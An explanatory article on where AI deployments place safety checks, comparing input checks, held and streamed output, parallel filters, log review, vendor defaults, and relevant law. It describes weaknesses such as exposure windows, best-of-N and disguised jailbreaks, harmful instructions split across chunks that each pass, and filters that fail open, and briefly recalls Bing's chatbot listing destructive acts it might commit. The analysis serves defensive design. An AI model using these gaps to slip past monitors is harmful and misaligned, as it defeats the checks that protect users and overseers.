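# Blocking prompts but reviewing answers later: where deployed AI systems place their safety checks

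## Where a check can sit in an AI pipeline

A chat assistant consists of a large language model, which is a program that writes text in reply to text, and the ordinary software around it. Some of that software tests what people send to the model and what the model writes back for unsafe content, such as weapons instructions, encouragement of self-harm or other people's private data. An input check is an automated test of the user's prompt, or of documents the software sends to the model along with the prompt. An output check is an automated test of what the model writes. Either check can block, which means stopping a prompt or answer so that the user does not receive the result, or flag, which means recording a suspected violation without stopping anything.

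Many companies that run AI assistants block prompts that fail a safety check, but they check the answer only while the user is already reading it, or later. Whether this is sensible depends on delay, false alarms and how much harm can still be prevented when a problem is found late. All three depend on the order of events after the user sends a prompt.

### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a pharmacy chain's website whether it is safe to take paracetamol with a cold remedy.

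According to *LLM Inference Benchmarking*, the chip maker NVIDIA's introduction to how such systems run, the model receives that one sentence along with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the chat and any documents the software has looked up, which here might include the leaflet for the cold remedy. An input check therefore has several texts to examine, and a harmful instruction can arrive inside a document that the customer never saw. The check runs before the model starts or just as it starts.

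If nothing blocks the request, it waits in a queue before the model processes it. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes two stages of processing. During "prefill", the model works through the prompt's tokens in parallel. During "decode", it produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on the prompt and every token before it. At ten milliseconds per token, an answer of 600 tokens, or about 450 words, takes six seconds to decode.

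The pharmacy's software can wait those six seconds and show the whole answer at once, or it can stream the answer, showing each piece as the model writes it. Chat products favour streaming because people can start reading almost immediately.

An output check can sit at more than one point in the pipeline. The software can hold text back, whole or in chunks, until it passes the check, an arrangement called held output. Or it can send the text straight to the screen while a parallel check runs. Either way, the finished exchange is usually logged, and software or people can examine it hours or weeks later. This later review costs little and can cover a long period. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading AI developers, says stored logs can reveal patterns that real-time detection misses, but acknowledges that many users may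 not want their conversations kept.

### Why the answer is harder to check than the prompt

An input check runs after the customer has finished typing, so the whole prompt is available, and a block at this point saves the company the work of generating an answer. An output check on a streamed answer has neither advantage. Only the part generated so far is available to check, and the customer is already reading it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator using a classifier built to judge complete texts can either hold the response until the check finishes, which makes the customer wait, or display it before the verdict and accept an "exposure window". OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* adds that partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

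A prompt also needs only one verdict, while an answer may need many. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes when those verdicts can be made. For an answer of *T* tokens, a check can run once at token *T*, at every token, or at chosen points in between, such as the end of each sentence. Checking every token gives the earliest possible warning, but it means judging fragments. A single check at token *T* has the full context, but by then the model has written everything, and with streaming the customer has read most of it.

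At each point on the schedule the check makes the same small calculation:

$$d = 1 \ \text{ if } \ p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{prompt, answer so far}) \ge \eta, \quad \text{otherwise } d = 0$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the text is unsafe, and η (eta) is the threshold at which the check reacts. If *d* = 0, the text goes out. If *d* = 1, the system of Yu and colleagues blocks or revises it. The formula doesn't require this response, and another operator could log the result instead.

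The difference between checking inputs and checking outputs narrows a little over a longer conversation. Each new input includes the earlier turns, so an input check that reads the history can examine the complete first answer when the customer writes again, although the customer has already read it by then.

### When a check runs and what it may do

When a check runs and whether it can block an answer are separate choices, but vendors' terminology tends to confuse them. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a parallel check that can block, though vendors call such checks "asynchronous", which sounds like mere record-keeping. In this mode, pieces of the answer go out immediately and may contain inappropriate material until the scan finishes. If the scan finds any, the software stops the pieces that follow. Other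 checks run before anything reaches the screen but have no power to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, keeps the two matters apart. It lists the points at which a company can monitor a running system, among them inputs, outputs and the model's internal computations, and then, separately, the actions open to the company, such as logging, filtering, flagging and shutting the system down. The Frontier Model Forum's range of actions is wider still and runs from modifying an answer, through ending the session, to calling the police. For the question of where to put a check, the distinction that matters most is between blocking and flagging. At the pharmacy it might work out like this:

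| When the check runs | If it may block | If it may only flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers (input check) | A customer pastes a card number into the chat, and the software rejects the message. | The message goes through, and the log notes a possible card number. |
| Before the customer sees the answer (output check on held output) | The answer contains another customer's address, and a standard apology appears instead. | A new filter, still on trial, scores the answer and logs the score. The answer appears regardless. |
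| While the answer appears (parallel check) | The answer breaks off in the middle of a list, and a notice takes its place. | The answer runs to its end, and a mark in the log sends it to a pharmacist. |
| After delivery (after-the-fact review) | Too late for this answer. The chain can close the account, which stops the next prompt. | A reviewer going through last week's chats marks one that gave a wrong dose. |

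The card number is a common example. *LLM guardrails*, Sobolik and George's guide from the monitoring firm Datadog, uses it to illustrate an input check. Its example of an output check is software that removes leaked access keys from an answer before returning it.

The blocks in the left-hand column do not all stop the same thing. Those in the top two rows can keep a harmful answer off the screen entirely. A block in the third row cuts the answer short, and NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges that the objectionable text may already have reached the user by then. The application's developer must decide how to respond, for example by clearing the screen or showing a warning. In the bottom row, it is too late to block the answer, so a block can only stop the person's future access.

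### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these checks rely on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. The question about the cold remedy might score 0.05 out of 1 for self-harm, and a message from someone who says they want to die might score 0.95. Some classifiers score an answer on its own, while an exchange classifier scores it together with the prompt that led to it. This helps with an answer like "yes, two more is fine", whose meaning depends on what the customer asked.

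Somebody has to set a threshold before software can use a score to stop or pass a message. With a threshold of 0.8, the software stops a message that scores 0.81 and passes one that scores 0.79. OpenAI tells programmers who use its moderation classifier to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and "not as an automatic blocking decision".

A check can make two kinds of error, which *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, explains with an email filter. A legitimate email sent to the spam folder is a false positive, and spam that reaches the inbox is a false negative, or missed detection. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check wrongly blocks or flags. If 1,000 customers ask harmless questions and the check stops 20 of them, the rate is 2 percent. A missed detection at the pharmacy would be a dangerous request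 in slang that the classifier scores at 0.3.

Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but causes the check to miss more harmful items. Google notes elsewhere in the course that error figures apply to one fixed threshold and change when it moves. A false positive rate therefore means little without the number of harmful items missed at the same threshold. An operator can also use two thresholds with one classifier, such as blocking at 0.95 and flagging at 0.6, which makes sense if a wrong block does more harm than a wrong flag.

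False-positive rates for prompts and streamed answers are also hard to compare. Yu and colleagues count a harmless answer as a false positive if the check flags it at any point. A harmless twenty-sentence answer checked after each sentence therefore gives the classifier twenty chances to be wrong, compared with one for a prompt.

Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. NVIDIA's definition includes time spent on queueing, prefill and the network. If the time to first token is half a second, the customer normally starts reading after that half second, while the rest of the answer is still being generated. If the pharmacy instead holds back the whole of a six-second answer, the customer sees nothing for six and a half seconds, plus however long the check takes.

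Exposure is the harmful text that a user has already seen when a block takes effect. For example, if bad advice begins at token 200 of a streamed answer and a parallel check stops the stream at token 300, the exposure is 100 tokens, or about 75 words. A model writing 100 tokens per second produces that much text in one second, and it is long enough to include a wrong dose.

### Refusals come from inside the model

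An AI assistant may refuse a dangerous request without any check having fired, because developers train their models to decline. One common method, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is to train the model to imitate examples of good refusals. Another is to reward it for the kinds of answer that people prefer. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a safer model as the first line of defence and external monitoring and control as the second.

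An outside check is separate software with its own threshold, so a company can tighten it quickly without changing the model. Outside checks and the model's own refusals also fail separately. The model may still refuse a prompt that slips past the input check, and an output check may still catch the response to a prompt that gets the model to answer instead of refusing. The two layers sometimes interfere with each other. OpenAI notes that a refusal can set off a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model declined to help with.

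A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it works, instead of the text. Although it sits inside the model, it belongs with the outside checks because it has its own training and its own threshold, and operators can use it to block or to flag. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes add very little delay but generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

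### Who controls which check

The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it, and the end user types into the product. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The pharmacy chain is only a deployer, and it probably rents access to another company's model over the internet.

In that position, the chain can test the customer's message before passing it on and the model's text before displaying it. It decides whether to stream, what to store in its own logs and who reads them. It has no influence on how the developer trained the model to refuse. It can't run a probe either, because the activations stay on the developer's servers, where the developer may be running its own probes and classifiers. If the chain instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy, and runs it on its own machines, it can install every kind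 of check or remove the ones that came with the model, and the developer has no practical way to stop it. The end user controls the wording of the prompt and what happens to the text once it is on the screen, including whether to copy it.

The developer and the deployer also know different things about the same request. OpenAI's classifiers score the requests that come from a deployer, but one deployer may serve many thousands of customers. In *Safety checks*, another of its guides for programmers, OpenAI therefore recommends that deployers attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each customer, so that it can block one person without blocking the deployer's other customers. It also asks deployers to prevent people it has blocked from opening new accounts, since deployers control sign-up.

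## What products do by default and what the law requires

The pharmacy chain will probably use the safety checks that come with the service it rents or the toolkit it installs, rather than write its own. Unless somebody changes the settings, the vendor decides where those checks sit. Vendors' manuals are therefore the best public evidence on whether deployers block prompts and only review answers later. The evidence is mixed. Several products treat prompts more strictly than answers, mainly when the customer streams answers, but Microsoft and AWS, which both rent out models through their clouds, by default hold back a streamed answer until it has passed a check.

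### Products that check the prompt more strictly

The clearest example is Kong's gateway, software that sits between an application and the models it calls and can inspect traffic in both directions. The gateway can send that traffic to AWS's classifiers to be checked. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, this check "by default guards input only" ("guardrail" is the vendors' usual word for a safety check). A customer who wants the answers checked too has to change a setting. If the pharmacy installed this gateway and left the setting alone, the gateway would block prompts that AWS's classifiers flag but would not check the model's replies.

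NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, reaches a similar result less directly. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit returns an error by default if a developer tries to combine streaming with output checks. The developer must then either enable the combination or wait for the whole answer. A second setting, `stream_first`, is on by default, so a developer who enables the combination only to get streaming also shows users unchecked text. The toolkit sends each 200-token chunk to the user before checking it, and the check includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user keeps everything that has arrived. NVIDIA also documents a "safety-first" configuration that checks each chunk before showing it, but the developer has to select it.

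Another gateway, Portkey, can block a prompt but not a streamed answer. If a prompt fails a blocking check, Portkey stops the stream before sending any tokens. It checks the answer only after the stream has finished, and the result is "informational only". The application doesn't receive that result unless the developer changes another setting. Customers also have to turn on prompt blocking, because Portkey runs all checks in a log-only mode by default. LangWatch, another gateway vendor, also only flags problems when it checks a finished answer that was streamed, though it offers a separate check on each chunk that can end the stream.

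Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, says in *Usage considerations* that its guardrails block prompts whether or not the customer streams the answer. Its handling of streamed answers depends on which web address the application calls. At one address, Cloudflare sends the whole answer and only logs the result of the check. At the other, it holds the entire answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece, even if the customer asked for a stream. Cloudflare lists full support for streaming as planned work, so the current behavior looks more like an unfinished feature than a considered view that answers need less checking than prompts.

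### Products that hold the answer back

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Its standard filter covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each graded safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter by default blocks both prompts and answers at medium severity or above. Customers can set a different threshold for each, for example blocking prompts at low severity or above and answers only at high.

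Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default in which streamed output is held in chunks for scanning, so the answer arrives in blocks. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from many developers, does the same by default. AWS calls this synchronous mode and says it is more accurate than the parallel alternative because it scans every chunk before the user gets it.

OpenAI Guardrails, a library that developers add to their own programs, is stricter than either by default. Streaming is off, so all checks finish before the user sees any of the answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels this "safe" and recommends it where compliance is critical. If the developer turns streaming on, the input checks still run first, but the answer goes straight to the user while the output checks run. The library can therefore be cited as evidence for opposite views of industry practice,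 depending on this setting.

| Product | What happens to the answer by default | What the customer can choose instead | Date of the manual page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Held in chunks until each passes | A parallel check | Undated |
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Held in chunks until each passes | A parallel check | January 2026 |
| OpenAI Guardrails (OpenAI) | Held whole, with streaming off | Streaming with a parallel check | Undated |
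| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Streaming with output checks is off; once on, each chunk appears before its check | A check before each chunk appears | Undated |
| AI AWS Guardrails Policy (Kong) | No check | A check on answers, alone or together with prompts | Undated |
| AI gateway (Portkey) | A check that only logs | Blocking, but only with streaming off | October 2026 |
| AI Gateway guardrails (Cloudflare) | If streamed: logged only at one address, held whole at the other | Blocking at either address with streaming off | August 2026 |

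Most of these pages are undated, and vendors rewrite them without notice. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, written when o1-preview was still offered, described Azure's parallel mode as a preview for customers Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. All customers can now use it, according to the current page, but the more cautious mode is still the default.

### What parallel mode costs the customer

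Microsoft promotes parallel mode as faster but acknowledges that the filter's decision comes late. The company guarantees a decision only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words. Its manual gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The prompt passes every filter, and the model starts sending the lyrics one token at a time. A message then marks a stretch of 991 characters as protected material, and the stream stops. Under the manual's rules, such a message applies only to text already sent, so the system had sent most of a page of lyrics before the block.

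That example matters commercially because Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models write. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the conditions. Since May 2024, the promise has excluded protected text that the parallel filter catches late. Program code caught late is still covered, but only if the customer follows the licence attached to it. For writing tools, the same terms require checks that block jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in prompts and protected text in answers. A customer who only flags protected text in answers therefore loses the cover altogether. These terms are unusually exact about where checks must be placed, and they put the financial risk of late detection on the customer.

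AWS's Bedrock can mask personal data by replacing a name or an email address in the text with a tag such as {NAME}, but not in parallel mode. Once a name has appeared on the customer's screen, a tag in the next chunk can't hide it. The pharmacy might value masking more than blocking, since masking lets a customer read the useful part of an answer without seeing somebody else's details.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for "customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries", a description that fits the pharmacy well. It suggests the parallel mode for internal development tools, creative writing assistants, and applications that can remove text after displaying it.

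### Taking an answer off the screen

A system can also remove text it has already displayed, which differs from blocking the text beforehand or apologizing for it afterward. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* makes this part of its standard design. The application sends the answer for checking in segments, either every *N* characters or in a sliding window that rereads recent text whenever *X* new characters arrive. When a segment fails, the application should stop the model immediately and "revoke" any harmful text already on the screen, or replace it with a prepared response.

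Alibaba Cloud's advice to revoke harmful text already on the screen seems to conflict with its statement that the system checks each segment before the user sees it. The most likely explanation is that a segment can pass on its own but turn out to be harmful when read with the next one. For example, the first half of a recipe for a poison may look like a chemistry lesson. Withdrawal is therefore useful even to an operator that holds output until it has been checked, though the user may have read the first half before it disappears.

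Some consumer chatbots have shown users an answer and then withdrawn it. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had written a list of destructive acts it said it might want to commit, before a generic error message replaced the list. In January 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had started to answer a question about free speech in China, then deleted its text and offered to talk about maths, coding and logic instead. Both cases appear to involve a parallel check, although an outsider can't rule out another mechanism. Withdrawing an answer keeps it out of the visible chat history and can spare a user who reads slowly or looks away. But Roose had already read enough of the deleted message to describe it in the newspaper, and withdrawal does little to stop someone who wants the answer and is watching for it.

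An application must also detect when it has displayed text that it should withdraw. In Azure's parallel mode, Microsoft sends the verdicts as separate messages with character positions, and the customer's program has to match them to the text on the screen. If a developer turns on this faster mode but skips the matching, the stream breaks off and the harmful text stays visible.

### Checks that only record

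Nearly every product also has a mode that flags content without blocking it. AWS calls it "detect", Microsoft "annotate" and Cloudflare "flag". LiteLLM, a gateway popular with programmers, has a "logging_only" mode that scans the stored prompt and answer after the call has finished, without delaying or changing the reply.

Vendors mostly present these modes as a stage in a rollout. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends running a new check in detect mode first and studying its errors before letting it block. Kong gives the same advice and provides a single switch between the two modes. But neither product ends the trial automatically. If the pharmacy turns on detect mode in March and the person responsible changes jobs in April, the check will keep flagging without blocking until someone notices.

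Bedrock has separate settings for prompts and answers, so a customer can block harmful prompts but only detect problems in answers. Cloudflare allows the same split for each category of harm. Most Azure customers can't do this for the four main harms, because turning off blocking for either prompts or answers requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. Other customers' closest option is the parallel mode, which still stops the stream when it finds a problem.

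Not every vendor starts customers in monitoring mode. The gateway maker API7 notes in *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, a post from August 2026, that its checks block unless the customer sets them to monitor.

A blocking check can also let content through unchecked when its classifier breaks down. If Azure's filter is offline or too slow, the request goes through without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and only an error note inside the response reveals it. This may be the most important default in the manual for an operator that chose Azure because it holds output. Cloudflare stops the request if the customer has set any category to block, and lets it through if the customer has asked only for flags. LangWatch replaces the answer with an error by default. TrueFoundry's gateway offers an intermediate setting that enforces the check but ignores breakdowns,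 and the company recommends it as a step toward full enforcement.

### Checks that the model's developer runs

Deployers' settings are only part of what happens to an answer, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own checks act on output too.

OpenAI places its checks differently depending on the user and the topic. Most users see an answer as it is generated. If OpenAI suspects someone of breaking its rules, it may hold the answer while it runs additional checks, and if the answer fails, the user sees none of it. OpenAI describes this as an early, mild measure, and blocking access as a later, harsher one. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API that some answers in those two fields may arrive late, or not at all, because of an extra check before delivery. This lets OpenAI spare nearly everyone the delay and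 still hold the answers it worries about most. But it does not hold a harmful answer if the user has aroused no suspicion and the subject is outside those two fields.

OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to what it can review later. For business customers whose agreements mean it keeps none of their data, it blocks individual requests in addition to applying its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The resulting error can arrive partway through a streamed response. It makes sense for a company to rely more on real-time blocking when it has no logs to review.

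Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when one of the company's classifiers detects a violation, the streaming answer stops partway with the label "refusal", and the text written so far remains in the response. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, because continuing the same conversation brings more refusals. Anthropic also warns that these interruptions technically count as successful responses. If a deployer such as the pharmacy monitors only its error rate, it will not notice them, even if they happen every day.

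### What deployers actually switch on

A product's default settings do not show how deployers use it. No public survey or audit appears to measure how many deployers check prompts, answers or both, or how many let each check block. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) comes closest, using data from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations. It measures the share of organisations on Bedrock that run agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as write text, without any guardrails. That measure does not show whether existing guardrails check prompts, answers or both.

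Practice probably departs from the manuals in both directions. Vercel's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for programmers, passes on users' advice to switch Azure to its parallel filter, so at least some deployers leave the cautious default for speed. In the other direction, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets a large company's central security team overrule its programmers by imposing the same checks on every account. Some products have no default. Databricks, a data-analysis company with its own gateway, asks the customer to pick the input or the output phase when attaching each check.

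Companies can combine these products, so one product's manual may not describe every check in a system. Suppose the pharmacy sends its traffic through Portkey to a model on Azure. Azure holds the streamed answer in chunks and filters each chunk before Portkey receives it. Portkey itself can do nothing about a harmful answer in a stream, so someone who read only its manual would wrongly conclude that the pharmacy blocks prompts but only reviews answers later. Looking only at gateways therefore overstates how often streamed answers go unchecked, at least where the model's host also filters them. Where a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the gateway may be the only check.

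### What the law requires

Laws in China, the European Union and California impose duties that a safety check could help meet, but none of the main ones requires an operator to hold an answer until it passes a check.

China comes closest to regulating when providers must detect illegal content. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers such content to act promptly, for instance by stopping its generation and transmission and removing it. The provider must also correct the model and report to the authorities. These duties begin only when the provider discovers the content, and the article doesn't specify how soon that must happen. A provider that checks an answer while sending it to the user and then revokes illegal text, as Alibaba Cloud advises, seems to meet the article's wording. A provider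 that finds the text in a log the next day might also meet it, though a regulator could question the delay.

TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, is more specific about prompts. It directs providers to screen what users type with keyword lists, classifiers or similar means, and to suspend service to a user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. For answers, it sets pass rates in sampled tests, such as 90 percent, but doesn't specify when a live answer must be checked. Of these rules, it comes closest to favouring checks on prompts over checks on answers. It is a standard that supports the Measures and lacks the force of a statute, although a provider seeking official approval has good reason to follow it.

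The EU's AI Act mainly requires monitoring over time. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must monitor their operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Both articles mainly concern review after the fact. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules beyond their original date of August 2026, and most ordinary chatbots fall outside them anyway. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

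California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and exempts those used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, which requires some way of reading what users write. A parallel check is harder to reconcile with the duty to prevent such content, because it is designed to let some text out before it acts. The law doesn't specify whether a sentence that appears for a second and then vanishes counts as a failure. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, along with their protocols for detecting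 suicidal thoughts in users and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicide.

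## Three views on where to block

The law lets operators choose where to put their checks, and the people who build and secure these systems disagree about where they should go. Some would block bad prompts but show users the answers right away and review them later. Others insist that no unchecked answer should reach a user. A third group sees later review as a safeguard in its own right, one that can catch things a live check can't. Few people hold the same view for every use. An engineer may be willing to stream a draft of a poem as it is generated, but want a banking assistant's entire answer checked before the user sees any of it.

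### Stop bad prompts and let answers run

An April 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co argues for this arrangement with product speed in mind. It says checks on prompts "almost always need to block", because letting a bad prompt through and catching the answer afterwards costs more and works less reliably. For answers, the post recommends blocking only where a violation would do immediate harm that the user can see, such as revealing personal data. All other checks can run after delivery as "an audit, not a gate", including scoring answer quality and checking compliance with company policies.

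A prompt is usually short and complete, so it is a convenient place to block a request. If somebody asks a pharmacy's AI assistant how to make methamphetamine from cold tablets, the software can reject the message before it generates any of the answer. It doesn't have to remove text the customer has already seen, and a customer whose harmless message is blocked can reword it and try again.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for deployers, recommends much the same thing. A small, cheap model first checks whether the user's message is harmful and returns true or false. The same model can screen web pages and emails for hidden instructions before the main model reads them. The guide then advises deployers to "regularly analyze outputs" for signs that an attack got through, and to consider slowing down or banning users who keep trying. It doesn't recommend a blocking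 check on the answer, although Anthropic runs its own classifiers on its models' answers. Portkey's late check on streamed answers fits this approach because the application can use the verdict to show a warning or try another model.

This argument depends heavily on the model's training. If the model already declines most dangerous requests, the input check has to catch only the ones it would have answered. A harmful request must then get past both the input check and the model's own refusal before any harmful text exists. In a low-stakes product, adding an output check that blocks may not justify the delay for every user. OpenAI limits its recommendation of streaming with parallel output checks to "low-risk, latency-sensitive applications".

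The input check and the model's own refusals may not fail independently, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the check misses one harmful prompt in ten and the model answers one in twenty. If the failures were unrelated, one harmful prompt in 200 would get through both, but if every prompt that got past the model also got past the check, one in twenty would. Some overlap seems likely, because people who write jailbreaks disguise their requests, and a disguise that works on the model has a fair chance of working on a small classifier that reads the same words. When it introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and answers, Anthropic (2025) pointed out that trained models remain vulnerable to very long prompts and to changes of style.

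### Check the answer before anyone reads it

Some harmful answers follow from prompts that nobody would want to block. For example, a mother might ask a pharmacy's AI assistant how much paracetamol a four-year-old can have, and the model might give an adult dose. An input check should pass her question, and the model's training gives it no reason to refuse. She may act on the wrong answer within a minute.

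A month after recommending that most output checks run as audits, tianpan.co published *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (May 2026), which describes an answer that goes wrong at token 200, with an invented dosage or a leaked email address. The check catches the error immediately, but the text has already appeared on the screen. The post calls this arrangement "stream-then-regret" and argues that most teams end up with it because they build streaming first and add checks later, without noticing that the checks have become much less effective. The two posts are compatible in principle, since the earlier one also recommends stopping personal data before display. But the later one also covers wrong medical claims and defamatory sentences, and an operator who takes all of these seriously will find few answers that can safely be shown unchecked.

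Some vendors have built products on this reasoning. Akka's *Streaming and flow control* explains that the company's software gathers text until it has enough to judge and releases it only if it passes, since "no protocol recalls" what a reader has already received. API7's *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* calls a block that comes after release "ineffective". Both companies sell software that holds text back, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute that a block after release comes too late for that particular answer.

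People who want answers checked before users see them disagree about how much text to hold. If a system holds the whole answer, as OpenAI recommends for compliance-critical uses, the check can take into account a warning in the last sentence that might make the first one safe. The drawback is that a streaming system ends up, as tianpan.co puts it, "serving a non-streaming experience".

Releasing the answer in chunks after checking each one, as Microsoft and AWS do by default, puts the opening on screen sooner than holding the whole answer. But instructions that are dangerous only as a whole can still get through in pieces that each pass. The problem is worse with very small chunks. In the blog's example, a check for personal data receives only the token "john" and can't detect the email address that the next four tokens will complete.

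Anthropic's live classifiers move further away from holding the full answer until it has been checked, since they can stop an answer partway and leave the user with the opening. This makes more sense given their purpose. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they target people with basic technical training who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company doesn't set out to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin. Weapons projects take a long time and many exchanges, so half a paragraph would give little help.

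In the pharmacy example, one wrong number given to the mother is enough to cause harm. The exposure an operator can accept therefore depends on how much text the harm requires. A parallel check that stops a stream after 100 tokens may be adequate against a weapons project that needs weeks of guidance, but useless against a leaked phone number.

### Review as a safeguard in its own right

Advocates of later review are concerned with a different kind of attack, made up of many exchanges that each look acceptable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question, but a person who asks both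 may be preparing for a break-in.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. A check that judges every message separately has hundreds of chances to make a mistake. A reviewer with the log can spot the repetition, whichever version succeeded. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that misuse through stolen passwords is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour, presumably because a thief's requests arrive under the name of a legitimate customer. The company concludes that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is "not sufficient", which implies that even a perfect check on single exchanges would miss some misuse.

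Another advantage of reviewing stored conversations is that the software can be slower and more thorough. A live classifier has to keep up with every conversation, which limits its size. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's offline classifiers as more powerful than its live ones, though they can't intervene immediately.

Review can also lead to action outside the conversation, which a filter that only blocks text can't take. OpenAI cuts off an individual user after a high-confidence violation. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI sends it a warning, and the organisation usually has seven days before it loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes rare cases in which the company may alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts after its software and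 trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Mistakes can also last longer than they would with a filter. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

Much of this case depends more on access to an account's history than on when the check runs. A live check with that access could also detect the two suspicious questions or the hundred near-identical prompts and block the next one. OpenAI does something like this when it holds answers for users it already suspects. But such a check needs stored conversations, or at least stored scores, so privacy, the main objection to review, is still a concern.

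### Precedents in computer security and social media

Computer security had a version of this argument in the 2000s. Organisations use network sensors to look for signs of intrusion in their traffic. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2007, describes two ways to place them. All traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, so it can block an attack. A passive sensor examines a copy while the original travels on to its destination. Held output resembles the inline sensor, and parallel checks and log reviews resemble the passive one.

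Engineers tried to make passive sensors block attacks. In a technique called session sniping, the sensor sends a message to the computers at both ends of a connection, making it appear to each that the other wants to end it. According to NIST's 2007 guide, the message often arrives too late, because the sensor must first detect the attack and then send the message across the network. By then the technique was no longer widely used. A parallel check that cuts off a streamed answer can also act too late. NIST generally advised installing sensors inline if they are meant to prevent attacks and passively if they are not. It later retired a draft revision without finalising it, so the 2007 guide has no successor.

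Yet passive sensors are more common, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, and detection is useful even when it doesn't stop anything. NIST mentions three uses. Logs help an organisation understand the threats it faces and choose its defences. People who know about the monitoring may be less likely to break the rules. An alert can also expose a fault in another defence, as when a sensor picks up traffic that the firewall should have blocked. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a harmful answer in the pharmacy's log has probably also found a prompt that the input check should have caught, or a kind of mistake that no input check could catch.

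The guide also contains an earlier version of the argument about patterns across conversations. If two sensors each receive one step of an attack, and each step looks harmless, the attack may go unnoticed unless someone combines the sensors' records.

Social media is another precedent, since platforms commonly publish first and moderate afterwards. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, Grimmelmann (2015) compares the two approaches. Moderating before publication applies the same rules to all content but makes readers wait. Moderating afterwards saves effort, because moderators look only where they are needed, but leaving unwanted material up for too long can be dangerous. As a warning, Grimmelmann cites the *Los Angeles Times*, which in June 2005 invited readers to rewrite an editorial on the Iraq War. Vandals posted hardcore pornography, and the newspaper closed the page in less than 48 hours.

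According to Grimmelmann, banning people afterwards can deter others only if moderators are reasonably open about why they ban people and members have enough invested in their accounts to mind losing them. A software company that runs its business on an AI provider's models has a great deal to lose, while someone who opened a free account this morning has little to lose because they can usually open another.

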